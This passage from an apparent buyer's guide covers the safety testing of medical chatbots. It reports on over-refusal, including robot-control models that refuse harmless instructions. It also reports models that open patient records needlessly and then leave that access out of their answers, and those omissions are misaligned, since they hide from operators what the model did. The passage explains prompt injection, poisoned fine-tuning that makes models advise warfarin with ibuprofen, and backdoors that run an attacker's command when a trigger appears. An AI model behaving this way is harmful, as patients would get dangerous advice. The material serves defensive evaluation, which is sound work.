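*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested a different kind of misuse by asking seven models to write medical disinformation. All seven were substantially vulnerable, including DeepSeek-R1 and a version of GPT-4o, which were the best at diagnosis. The disinformation would probably harm the people who read it later, so the pharmacy would treat this as a risk to the public more than to the customer in the chat.

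Every model named in these studies now has a successor. Pan and colleagues published in July 2026, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may resist the same attacks better, and they may also fail in ways that no one has looked for yet. The pharmacy needs results for the model it is about to use, and journals publish too slowly to provide them.

### What developers' own evaluations can tell a buyer

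A developer usually tests its new model itself and, on the day of release, publishes some of the results in a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Two kinds of result look relevant to a medical buyer. One is the model's score on a health benchmark such as HealthBench. The other is how often the model resists prompt injection, such as hidden instructions in a web page that an assistant reads.

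The pharmacy can't answer its question from either result, or from both together. The original HealthBench measures the quality of answers to people who aren't attacking the system, and o3's performance under attack shows that a high score doesn't guarantee resistance. A model that ignores a command to send someone's data to a stranger in a general injection test may still accept a false dose from a leaflet that contains no command. To measure medical harm under attack, the tester has to put hostile text into medical cases and have the answers graded for harm to the patient.

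Independent researchers have begun testing medical models with hostile inputs, but the practice is not yet routine. Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Microsoft, introduced *MedRiskEval*, a benchmark of medical risks. They note that most existing risk evaluations rely on general safety benchmarks. Pan and colleagues similarly find that health evaluations still depend heavily on fixed questions. Neither paper surveys 2026 system cards, so neither shows that every developer omits tests of medical models with hostile inputs. Developers may also run tests that they don't publish.

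A buyer can settle the matter for a particular model by asking its developer for a few specific things:

- the medical scenarios and who rated their harm
- where in the model's input the hostile text appeared
- the rate of unsafe answers with and without the attack
- who graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed.

If the developer has only a health score and a separate injection score, the pharmacy will have to run the combined test itself, on its own chatbot with its own leaflets and filters. It should do this even if the developer has good results, because the developer can't test leaflets it hasn't seen.

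Some developers may object that publishing such tests would give attackers working instructions. As a reasonable compromise, Lee and colleagues published the design, the results and redacted examples, and offered the full attack text and logs to editors and qualified reviewers on request. A developer could give an assessor the same access under a confidentiality agreement. The pharmacy's customers would still have to trust the assessor, but they would no longer depend entirely on the company that sells the model.

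## Checking for tampered training data and models

The tests so far covered attempts to manipulate a sound model while it was in use. A supplier, or anyone with access to the supplier's data, could also tamper with a model before the pharmacy buys it, so that it gives bad advice on one subject.

### How a compromised model reaches a buyer

Developers first train a language model on text largely from the web, which is called *pretraining*, and then fine-tune it. The result is a file of parameters, or *weights*. An attacker can publish false text where the developer will collect it, add bad examples to the fine-tuning data, or alter the finished weights and offer the file for download. The attacker may want the model to be wrong about a whole subject, or may plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the *trigger*.

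Hospitals that must keep records on their own computers often choose models they can download. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, note that an attacker could offer a tampered copy on Hugging Face, the largest public library of such models. Users also share *adapters*, small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. According to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (2026), one adapter with a backdoor can spread to many applications as people combine adapters and pass them on.

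Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, fine-tuned BioGPT, a small biomedical model, on examples that put the wrong term into answers about breast cancer care. One poisoned version recommended mesna, which protects the bladder during chemotherapy, to a patient with diarrhoea who needed loperamide. Its answers scored almost the same as clean ones on automatic measures of fluency. The team counted how often the planted terms appeared but did not rate how harmful the answers were. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false medical facts without training the model, by editing 1.1% of its weights. Its other performance was largely unaffected.

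### Poisoned fine-tuning in three medical tasks

The fullest medical test is in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, by Yang, Jin and colleagues, which is also the source of the earlier figure on GPT-4 and vaccines. The team had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records, and used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing.

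Each model had three tasks for each patient: advising whether to give a COVID-19 vaccine (prevention), listing the tests the patient needed (diagnosis), and suggesting drugs (treatment). The simulated attacker wanted the model to discourage vaccination, recommend unnecessary scans, and prescribe ibuprofen with warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

In the prompt arm, the team added a malicious instruction to the operator's part of the text, where a patient would not see it, as a dishonest operator could. In the fine-tuning arm, they trained models on the bad answers from the first attack, then asked ordinary questions with no malicious instruction. They also fine-tuned each model on clean answers as a control. For three of the models, the table gives the percentage of test patients who received each recommendation.

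| Model and condition | Vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | Ultrasound | CT | X-ray | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unaltered | 88.1 | 1.0 | 43.3 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o, malicious prompt | 6.5 | 61.2 | 93.5 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o, clean fine-tuning | 99.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 75.0 | 71.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o, poisoned fine-tuning | 20.4 | 60.2 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4, unaltered | 100.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 | 48.8 | 32.3 | 24.9 |
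| GPT-4, malicious prompt | 4.0 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 90.0 | 63.2 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4, clean fine-tuning | 99.5 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 58.2 | 33.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4, poisoned fine-tuning | 2.5 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 88.6 | 62.2 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, unaltered | 99.5 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 79.5 | 74.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, malicious prompt | 2.5 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, clean fine-tuning | 100.0 | 5.5 | 36.3 | 73.6 | 87.6 | 46.8 |
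| Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned fine-tuning | 12.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

The fairest way to measure the effect of poisoning is to compare the clean and poisoned fine-tuned versions of each model. The difference is very large for vaccines and the drug pair. The five other models, all open, mostly followed the same pattern. The clean version matters as a control for Llama-2 70B because the original model recommended the vaccine to only 8% of patients before any attack, which left the malicious prompt little to change. The model recommended it to 87% after clean fine-tuning and 2% after poisoned fine-tuning.

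PMC-Llama, a model specialised in medicine, resisted the malicious prompt better than the others, but only because it was bad at following instructions. Fine-tuning it on poisoned data still made it suggest the drug pair for 74% of patients. (The article gives its MRI figure after poisoning as 7.06%, with a confidence interval of 82% to 91%, so the figure is probably missing a digit.) Newer models were no safer than older ones. The results were similar on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, except that the malicious prompt changed GPT-4's vaccine advice much less.

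The attack needed a large share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data, and bad recommendations became more frequent as that share rose. For CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off at about 75%, while for vaccines and ultrasound it kept growing. One likely reason the attack needed so many bad examples is that these models had no secret trigger. Clean and poisoned examples gave opposite answers to the same question, so the model learned a mixture of the two. This is fairly good news for a buyer, because anyone who asked a heavily poisoned model about vaccines for a dozen patients would notice the problem.

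### Why ordinary scores miss the tampering

A buyer who looked only at benchmark scores would probably not notice that a model had been poisoned. Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on three standard sets of medical questions and concluded that the clean and poisoned versions performed at the same level, which slightly overstates the result. The version poisoned on vaccines scored 69.9% on one set, against 73.6% for its clean counterpart, and the version poisoned on drugs scored 61.2% on another, against 67.7%. Both gaps are more than three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the version poisoned on diagnostic tests scored higher than its clean counterpart on all three sets. A buyer normally sees one score and has no clean counterpart to compare it with, so a gap of a few points wouldn't reveal the poisoning.

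Tampering is harder to detect when it takes effect only in response to a trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes BadCLM, an attack on four clinical models fine-tuned on MIMIC-III. The attack succeeded in 90% of cases when the trigger was present, and the models kept their accuracy when it wasn't. Goh and colleagues hope that harder tests of clinical reasoning will expose hidden tampering, because flawed logic should show up in complex cases. That seems plausible for a model that has learned false information about a subject, but less so for a backdoored model, which can reason well when the trigger is absent.

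Yang and colleagues tried several ways to detect or undo the damage:

- **Inspecting weights.** In Llama-3.3 70B, the adapters trained on more poisoned examples had larger maximum weights. The difference was visible only beside a clean adapter, and the team acknowledges that nobody can tell from a single model whether its weights are unusually large.
- **Shrinking weights.** They replaced each weight x with x(1 − αe^(−x)), where α was between 0.002 and 0.016. This cut the attack success rate for X-rays from 100% to 72% but did less for other tasks. For weights near zero the formula removes less than 2% of each, so it isn't obvious why it should work at all, and another team should repeat the experiment.
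- **Rewording questions.** When GPT-4o paraphrased the questions first, the success of poisoned fine-tuning fell by an average of 43% for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama-3.3. An attacker can train on paraphrased questions too, and then the reductions mostly disappeared.
- **Asking another model.** GPT-4 tried to tell malicious answers from clean ones and was right less than 1% of the time. Guessing would do far better on an even mixture, so it presumably called nearly every malicious answer clean.

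For the prompt arm there is a simpler remedy, which the team also recommends: let users see all the instructions that the model receives.

### False medical text in web-scale data

Fine-tuning data is small enough for people to read, but pretraining data is too large to check this way. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues put false medical text into a popular training dataset and trained models on the altered data. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon on the team, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data."

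According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training tokens, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, perhaps a few hundred long web pages. The increase is modest compared with Yang's results, but a small increase is harder to spot, and a widely used model would expose many patients to the harmful completions.

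Alber and colleagues proposed checking answers against a *biomedical knowledge graph*, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The review reports that this check caught 91.9% of harmful answers and that about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, was 85.7%.

The check doesn't depend on how the model went wrong, so it could also catch bad answers from a backdoor nobody knows about. However, a graph can only test the claims in an answer, so the check could easily miss an answer that leaves out a warning. And as with the automatic graders described earlier, most of its alarms could be false if the product rarely gives bad answers.

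### How many documents an attacker needs

Backdooring a large model takes about as many poisoned documents as backdooring a small one, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). People used to assume that a bigger training set would make poisoned documents less effective. The team pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also decided whether a trigger could make a model comply with harmful requests, even when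 the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, from this and other studies, that 100 to 500 samples can compromise healthcare AI systems regardless of dataset size. The evidence does not support so strong a claim for medical chatbots. Gibberish is easy to teach and would alarm any patient who saw it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

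Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data of three small models, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks on a user's computer. The backdoor made a model run an attacker's command when its input contained a trigger. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and 32 attempts per prompt, the largest model ran the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string planted in the input. The poisoned models never ran the command on a standard set of harmless prompts, and they matched clean models on tests of ability.

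That 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the command appeared for only 1.4% of prompts. So an attacker who wants more than gibberish from a finished product probably needs far more than 250 documents, although nobody has established the number for harmful medical advice.

The evidence on model size also conflicts. In Hu's experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text in public discussions to make models prefer one name over another. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest and under 15% in the largest. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning corrects a general preference but rarely removes a response to a specific trigger.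 Both teams used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is unclear whether either result holds for those.

### What a buyer can check

The buyer should first ask where the data and weights came from. Goh and colleagues propose that developers document their sources and filters, the hospital's IT security team verify that documentation and test for backdoors, and a clinical committee judge the model's medical performance. This division makes sense because a clinician can't authenticate a file and a security engineer may not recognise a dangerous drug combination. For a model fine-tuned on hospital notes, the documentation should list the systems the notes came from and the period they cover. The buyer should also ask who could add or change training examples.

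A *digital signature* lets the buyer confirm that a file is exactly the one the developer released, since changing even one weight makes the signature invalid. It would reveal a tampered copy on a download site, but not poisoning that occurred before the developer signed the file. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* notes that public repositories still lack strong signing, records of origin and automatic backdoor checks.

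A buyer can also compare the model with a reference model. For an open model, the best reference is the original version from before fine-tuning, because the buyer can compare both weights and answers. Abtahi and colleagues suggest running models from several vendors side by side and having clinicians investigate disagreements, but they say this approach is unvalidated. Yang's unaltered models recommended the vaccine to anywhere from 8% to 100% of the same patients, so a hospital would have to investigate many disagreements that tampering didn't cause. Models might also agree on a wrong answer if they were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

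The most practical check is to test the subjects where a wrong answer would do the most harm. The pharmacy can take these from its hazard list and ask the model about each one for many different patients. It should also repeat questions with one irrelevant detail changed, such as a brand or hospital name, and see whether the advice changes. This might reveal a trigger made of ordinary words, but it has almost no chance of finding one that is a rare string, because there are too many to try.

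| Check | What it can find | Can a customer of a closed model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the pretraining data | Unreliable or unknown sources | No; can only ask the developer |
| Verify a signature on the weights | Changes made after release | No; never receives the file |
| Compare weights with a clean version | Signs of poisoned fine-tuning | No |
| Inspect the customer's own fine-tuning data | Planted examples | Yes |
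| Compare answers with another model | Unusual advice on a subject | Yes |
| Test high-harm subjects | False beliefs and some triggers | Yes |
| Check answers against a knowledge graph | False medical claims | Yes |

A *closed* model, such as GPT-4o, is one that customers use over the internet without holding its weights. Its customers are less exposed to tampered downloads, but they can't do the first three checks. They can ask for a fixed, dated version and for notice of any change, but they can't confirm that the same weights are in use from one day to the next. Tampered data in a customer's own fine-tuning set can also poison a closed model, as Yang and colleagues showed with GPT-4 and GPT-4o through an ordinary commercial fine-tuning service. The best substitute for the checks customers can't do would be an independent assessor whom the developer allows to examine its training records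 and weights.

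## Deciding how many tests are enough

The pharmacy's testers might attack its chatbot 300 times and never get a dangerous answer. They can then calculate which failure rates are implausible, but they can't conclude that the rate is zero, because a chatbot that fails on one attack in 1,000 would pass the same test about three times out of four.

### What a clean run supports

If the chatbot fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

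(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 tests with no successful attack supports the claim that the attack success rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such tests. The imaginary clinic's fifty failed attacks support only a claim of below 6%, even if the supplier's staff chose them well. One successful attack in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the pharmacy would then need about 475 tests to claim a rate below 1%.

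The pharmacy should fix the number of tests beforehand and report every run. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests by luck. If its developer makes a trivial change after each failed run and starts again, the chatbot has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 runs. Testing many hazards causes a similar problem. For the pharmacy to be 95% confident about 20 hazards at once, the upper bound on each hazard's failure rate after n clean tests must be about 6/n instead of 3/n, so it needs twice as many clean tests per hazard to establish the same bound.

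### Very small tests

Many medical tests are nowhere near this size. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes that most red teaming of medical models covers isolated subjects or relies on small sets of hostile prompts. When Lee and colleagues attacked flagship models, they made five attempts on each, and all five succeeded against GPT-5. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

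rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

When the rate is 100%, the part after the ± is zero, so the formula implies complete certainty after five attempts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula usually understates the uncertainty in small tests.

An exact two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For GPT-5, where all five attacks succeeded, the lower limit is the success rate at which five successes in a row would happen 2.5% of the time. That is the fifth root of 0.025, or 48%, so the attack might work on GPT-5 only about half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, where four of five attacks succeeded, the exact interval runs from 28% to 99.5%, so the test doesn't show that Claude resists the attack any better. Exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which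 puts the lower limit for GPT-5 at 57%. By either method, the models were clearly vulnerable to this attack.

### Repeated runs are not new scenarios

The attack on the three cheaper models succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, which gives a Wilson interval of about 88% to 97%. The interval assumes independent trials, but the conversations were repeated runs of 12 scenarios on three models, and three of the six failed attacks came from the same scenario on the same model.

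*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a *clustered standard error* for such data. A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate, and the clustered version accounts for the tendency of results in the same group to agree. Grouping the 108 conversations by scenario raises the standard error from 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points. On one reading benchmark, Miller found a clustered error three times the ordinary one. Even 3.1 points may be too low, since Bowyer and colleagues' simulations show that clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there is little data.

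The problem can be worse when no test fails. If the pharmacy's 300 tests are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and each scenario gives the same result every time, the pharmacy has only 30 independent tests. The upper bound is then 10% instead of 1%.

Repeats still have some value, which Miller's formula makes clear. With n scenarios and K runs of each,

variance of the average = (variance between scenarios + variance between runs / K) / n

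More runs reduce only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, going from one run to four halves the total variance, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few runs of each scenario, the pharmacy should spend its money on new scenarios. Miller also advises against turning down the model's randomness to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

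The testers should also say which population their figure describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider range of similar questions, and estimates of the latter are more uncertain.

### What many attempts do to a low rate

In the earlier example, a hundred attempts turned a 2% success rate into 87%, and the same calculation applies to much rarer failures. For an attack that works once in 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

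1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

A test run without failures therefore gives little assurance against a patient attacker. If the true failure rate is at the upper bound of 3/n, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that 1,000 random attempts would have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, the pharmacy would need to run about 58,000 tests without a failure.

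This calculation overstates the effect of repetition when some targets are much harder than others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried to make an assistant carry out five malicious tasks. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been almost 100%. It was lower because the tasks differed in difficulty, and repeating an attack does little when the model almost always resists it.

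Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this by giving each message its own failure probability:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of the risk often comes from the few messages most likely to make the model fail. A team, mostly at Anthropic, measured the probability of failure for each test message, fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to larger numbers of messages. When they used 900 messages to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. This lets a developer estimate the risk of failures it hasn't seen yet. But an error of a factor of ten could easily turn a pass into a fail, and the forecasts depend on future messages resembling the test messages and on attackers not adapting.

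### Why these bounds fail against an attacker

All the bounds above hold only if future messages resemble the test sample. Like average accuracy, they are unreliable against an attacker, who looks for the exceptions. If one of 10,000 wordings of a request for a dangerous dose always works, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of missing it.

Attackers also adapt to the defence, so fixed attack sets overstate robustness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), CAISI, and Pan and colleagues all found this. Running more tests from the same set doesn't help, because it gives a more precise estimate of robustness to those fixed attacks, not to attackers who adapt.

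A large number of adaptive attacks doesn't restore the bound either. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on one defence. The formula would give an upper bound on the leak rate of 1 in 5,000, but the attacks came from a program that revised its strategy as it went. They were neither independent nor a random sample of what other attackers would try. The result is still impressive, but it shows only that this attacker failed after 15,000 attempts.

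A failed search may also mean that the attacker was poor. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, tried an adaptive attack program that made no progress against most of the models and defences in the study. It did not count this as evidence of robustness and limited its claim to fixed attacks. A useful check is to run the same attacker against a deliberately weakened version of the product. If the attacker breaks the weak version in an hour but fails against the real one for a week, that failure is some evidence of robustness.

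### Setting the pass mark

One overall rate does not show how much harm an attack does, so the pharmacy can set a limit for each level of harm. CAISI likewise recommends looking at tasks separately. The limits below are only examples, and the table assumes independent tests.

| Level of harm | Limit per attack | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if one fails | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at the limit |
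|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5% | 60 | 95 | 99% |
| Moderate | 1% | 300 | 475 | 63% |
| Serious | 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 10% |
| Critical | 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 1% |

**Effort.** A pass mark can also be based on the effort needed to break the system. For example, a system might pass if two skilled testers who know how its filters work can't break it in ten working days. This suits an adaptive attacker better than a rate does, and it can distinguish between systems that all fail eventually. In the 2026 evaluation of injection defences, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer.

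A pass mark based on attacker effort has a weakness, because only the first attacker has to make the effort. A wording that took an expert two weeks to find could be on a forum the next day for others to copy. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 400 people making over 250,000 attempts on 13 models, each of which failed at least once. Some families of attack worked across models and scenarios, and those that beat the stronger models were especially likely to beat the weaker ones.

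Pharmacists also make mistakes, and a forged letter can fool them. It seems fair to ask whether a chatbot does worse than people or older software, but only if both face the same attacks. A comparison on ordinary cases, such as Doctronic's 500-case comparison of its prescribing system with clinicians, doesn't show how either performs under attack. Even equal failure rates could mean more harm from the chatbot, because every copy shares the same weakness, while a letter that fools one pharmacist may not fool her colleague.

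Comparing systems also requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, the pharmacy would need about 2,300 independent tests of each system. It could need fewer if it gave both systems the same questions and compared their results question by question, as Miller recommends. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics library for such tests, warns that the results of two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

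### When the grader makes mistakes

If a clinician spends two minutes on each answer, 30,000 answers take 1,000 hours. Most testers will therefore use an automatic grader, and its mistakes change the arithmetic. If it catches 83% of dangerous answers, the upper bound after a run with no flags is

3 / (0.83 × n)

so 300 tests support only "below 1.2%", and the 1% claim needs about 360.

False alarms matter more when failures are very rare. A grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of sound answers will produce about 150 flags in 30,000 tests, even if the chatbot never fails. The correction formula from the medical tests can't help much, because nobody will know the false alarm rate precisely enough to detect a true failure rate of 0.01%. Clinicians therefore have to read all the flagged answers, but the number is manageable.

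Testers also need to know how many dangerous answers the grader misses. The 3/n rule applies here too: to claim that the grader misses fewer than 5%, they must give it about 60 varied dangerous answers and have it catch every one. Simple graders can be especially misleading. Jones and colleagues used keywords as one rough sign of a harmful answer, which was suitable for testing forecasts. In a pharmacy, a grader that searched for "thalidomide" would flag a warning never to take it in pregnancy, and would miss a dangerous answer that used a brand name instead.

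### Is a numerical threshold worth having?

Medical device engineers disagreed about this long before chatbots. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, stated there was no agreement on how to estimate the probability of software failures statistically. It required makers to assume a probability of 100%, according to Johner Institute's *Probability of software defects* (2023). IEC/TR 80002-1, a technical report that BSI publishes, advises makers to judge most software risks by severity alone, partly because software doesn't wear out and fail at random.

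FDA takes a similar view of security. Its 2026 guidance, as quoted by the healthcare risk management company Censinet, rules out estimating an incident's likelihood from "historical data or modeling". In an earlier edition, quoted by the device security company MedCrypt, FDA told device makers to focus instead on exploitability, or how far someone could exploit a device's weaknesses.

The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, however, calls the 100% rule highly problematic and argues that makers can estimate these probabilities realistically. The 2015 edition of the standard dropped the rule. A maker who must treat every failure as certain gets no credit for making failures rarer. The point about wear also applies only partly to language models. Models choose words partly at random, so testers can measure how often a given message causes a failure, although they can't know which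 messages an attacker will send.

For the worst harms, a numerical limit on risk is hard to support with testing. MEDTEQ's *ISO 14971*, a blog post on acceptable risk, discusses limits for death of one in a million and one in 100 million per year. It also notes that acceptable risk is much harder to set for indirect harm, such as a missed diagnosis. A chatbot's harms are mostly indirect. If a patient asks the pharmacy's chatbot ten questions a year, the looser limit allows one fatal answer in ten million. Showing by sampling that the chatbot meets this limit would take about 30 million tests without a fatal answer, and the result still wouldn't cover an attacker.

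A threshold is probably best used to reject products. A chatbot that exceeds a modest limit on successful attacks from a fixed set is not ready, even if its attackers are not clever. One that stays below the limit should then face an independent team that adapts its attacks for an agreed length of time. The pharmacy should hold back the release if that team finds even one attack that repeatedly causes a critical harm, because a real attacker would need only one.

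## Limiting the harm when an attack succeeds

Even if skilled testers fail to break the pharmacy's chatbot in ten days, they may have missed an attack that works. The pharmacy therefore also needs safeguards that limit the harm when an attack succeeds.

A single request can show what each safeguard does. Suppose the pharmacy now lets its chatbot renew prescriptions. A customer asks to renew her isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. She is eight weeks pregnant, and the pregnancy is in her record. But someone has planted a false leaflet in the pharmacy's collection stating that new guidance allows the drug in pregnancy, and the program retrieves it in response to her request.

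### Fewer permissions

If the chatbot can't renew isotretinoin, the customer may get bad advice but she won't get more tablets. She may still take the ones she has at home, which no limit on the chatbot's powers can prevent. The restriction also means that other customers have to wait for a pharmacist. Fewer will have to wait if the pharmacy lets the chatbot renew drugs such as hay fever tablets, but not those that are dangerous in pregnancy.

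Software has to limit what a model can access, because models don't reliably follow a written policy. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models clinical tasks on synthetic patient records and a tool that returned identifying details, which only some of the tasks needed. Under the strictest of four policies, three of the models called the tool needlessly in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. The most effective attack was a user's unsupported claim that someone had approved the access. Under the three stricter policies, it led to a needless call in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a plain request. Claude Opus 4.8 made no needless calls, but under one policy it skipped 15% of the calls its tasks required.

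Under the strictest policy, the identifying details were missing from the answer after 48% to 93% of the needless calls, depending on the model. Someone reading only those answers would not have known that the model had opened the records, so the operator also needs a log of tool calls.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Text that an outsider could have written should not determine what the software does. The pharmacy can have one copy of the model read leaflets and write replies, without access to tools. Renewals would go through a separate form, where ordinary software takes the customer's identity from her login and the drug and dose from her current prescription. A command hidden in a leaflet then could not trigger or change a renewal.

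This doesn't stop the example attack, because the customer is asking for a drug that is already on her list. The leaflet also contains a false fact instead of a command, and the model may repeat it. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models on text containing false medical evidence and reports that the evidence often misled them. A check of 1,600 sampled answers found no refusals.

Separation also makes the chatbot less useful. If a specialist's letter lowers a patient's dose, the chatbot can't update the prescription, so the patient has to wait for staff to do it.

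### Filters on input and output

An input filter can stop known attacks and crude commands with little overhead, but it would probably let this request through because the customer's message is ordinary and the leaflet reads like any other.

The output filter checks a draft such as "I have renewed your isotretinoin," which is a good answer for most customers but dangerous for one who is pregnant. *MedGuardBench* (2026) points out that ordinary safety filters check only the content, so the same reply gets the same result for every patient. It proposes training filters on patient profiles instead. A filter that could read the customer's record would be more likely to catch the problem.

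Output filters miss many errors even when no one is attacking the system. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared two automatic checks with physicians' judgements of draft messages to patients. The basic check found 29% of the specific errors that physicians had identified. The better one found 58%, but more than half of the errors it flagged were false alarms. An attacker who can tailor his wording to the filter may get errors past it more often.

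Operators often add a cautionary instruction as well. In the invented-detail study, such an instruction reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) found much the same with newer models. Although the models were explicitly instructed not to assume anything about a patient's condition that they hadn't been told, every one made mistakes on more than a third of the questions on average.

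### The cost of refusing

A parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets may ask what dose is fatal. If a filter blocks the question because it looks like a suicide risk or a poisoning plot, the parent loses time in what may be an emergency. *CLINIC* (2025) tests for this kind of mistake with questions built from harmless medical phrases that contain alarming words, such as "kill bacteria" or "opioid use for palliative care".

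Recent models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended questions in nine languages and found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, which English-only testing would have missed. These figures count only replies that declined to answer and gave no useful information. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, also counts replies that steer the user to another subject, a definition that would probably give higher rates here.

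Refusals of harmless requests can be much more common in other settings. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients. On average the models refused 11.9% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Across the models, refusing harmless instructions had almost no correlation with refusing harmful ones. A developer who claims that frequent refusals are necessary for safety should therefore have to show evidence.

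False alarms also accumulate. If four filters each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%

The pharmacy can reduce the harm by making each refusal useful. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) score models on whether they withhold dangerous details and whether they offer a safe alternative. They find that external filters are weak at offering safe alternatives. When a question about an overdose is blocked, the chatbot should at least show an emergency number and a way to reach a pharmacist.

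### Fixed rules outside the model

Ordinary software can check every renewal against a table of drugs and patient conditions. It refuses to renew isotretinoin for a pregnant patient, whatever the model has written. This layer stops the example attack because the software never reads the false leaflet.

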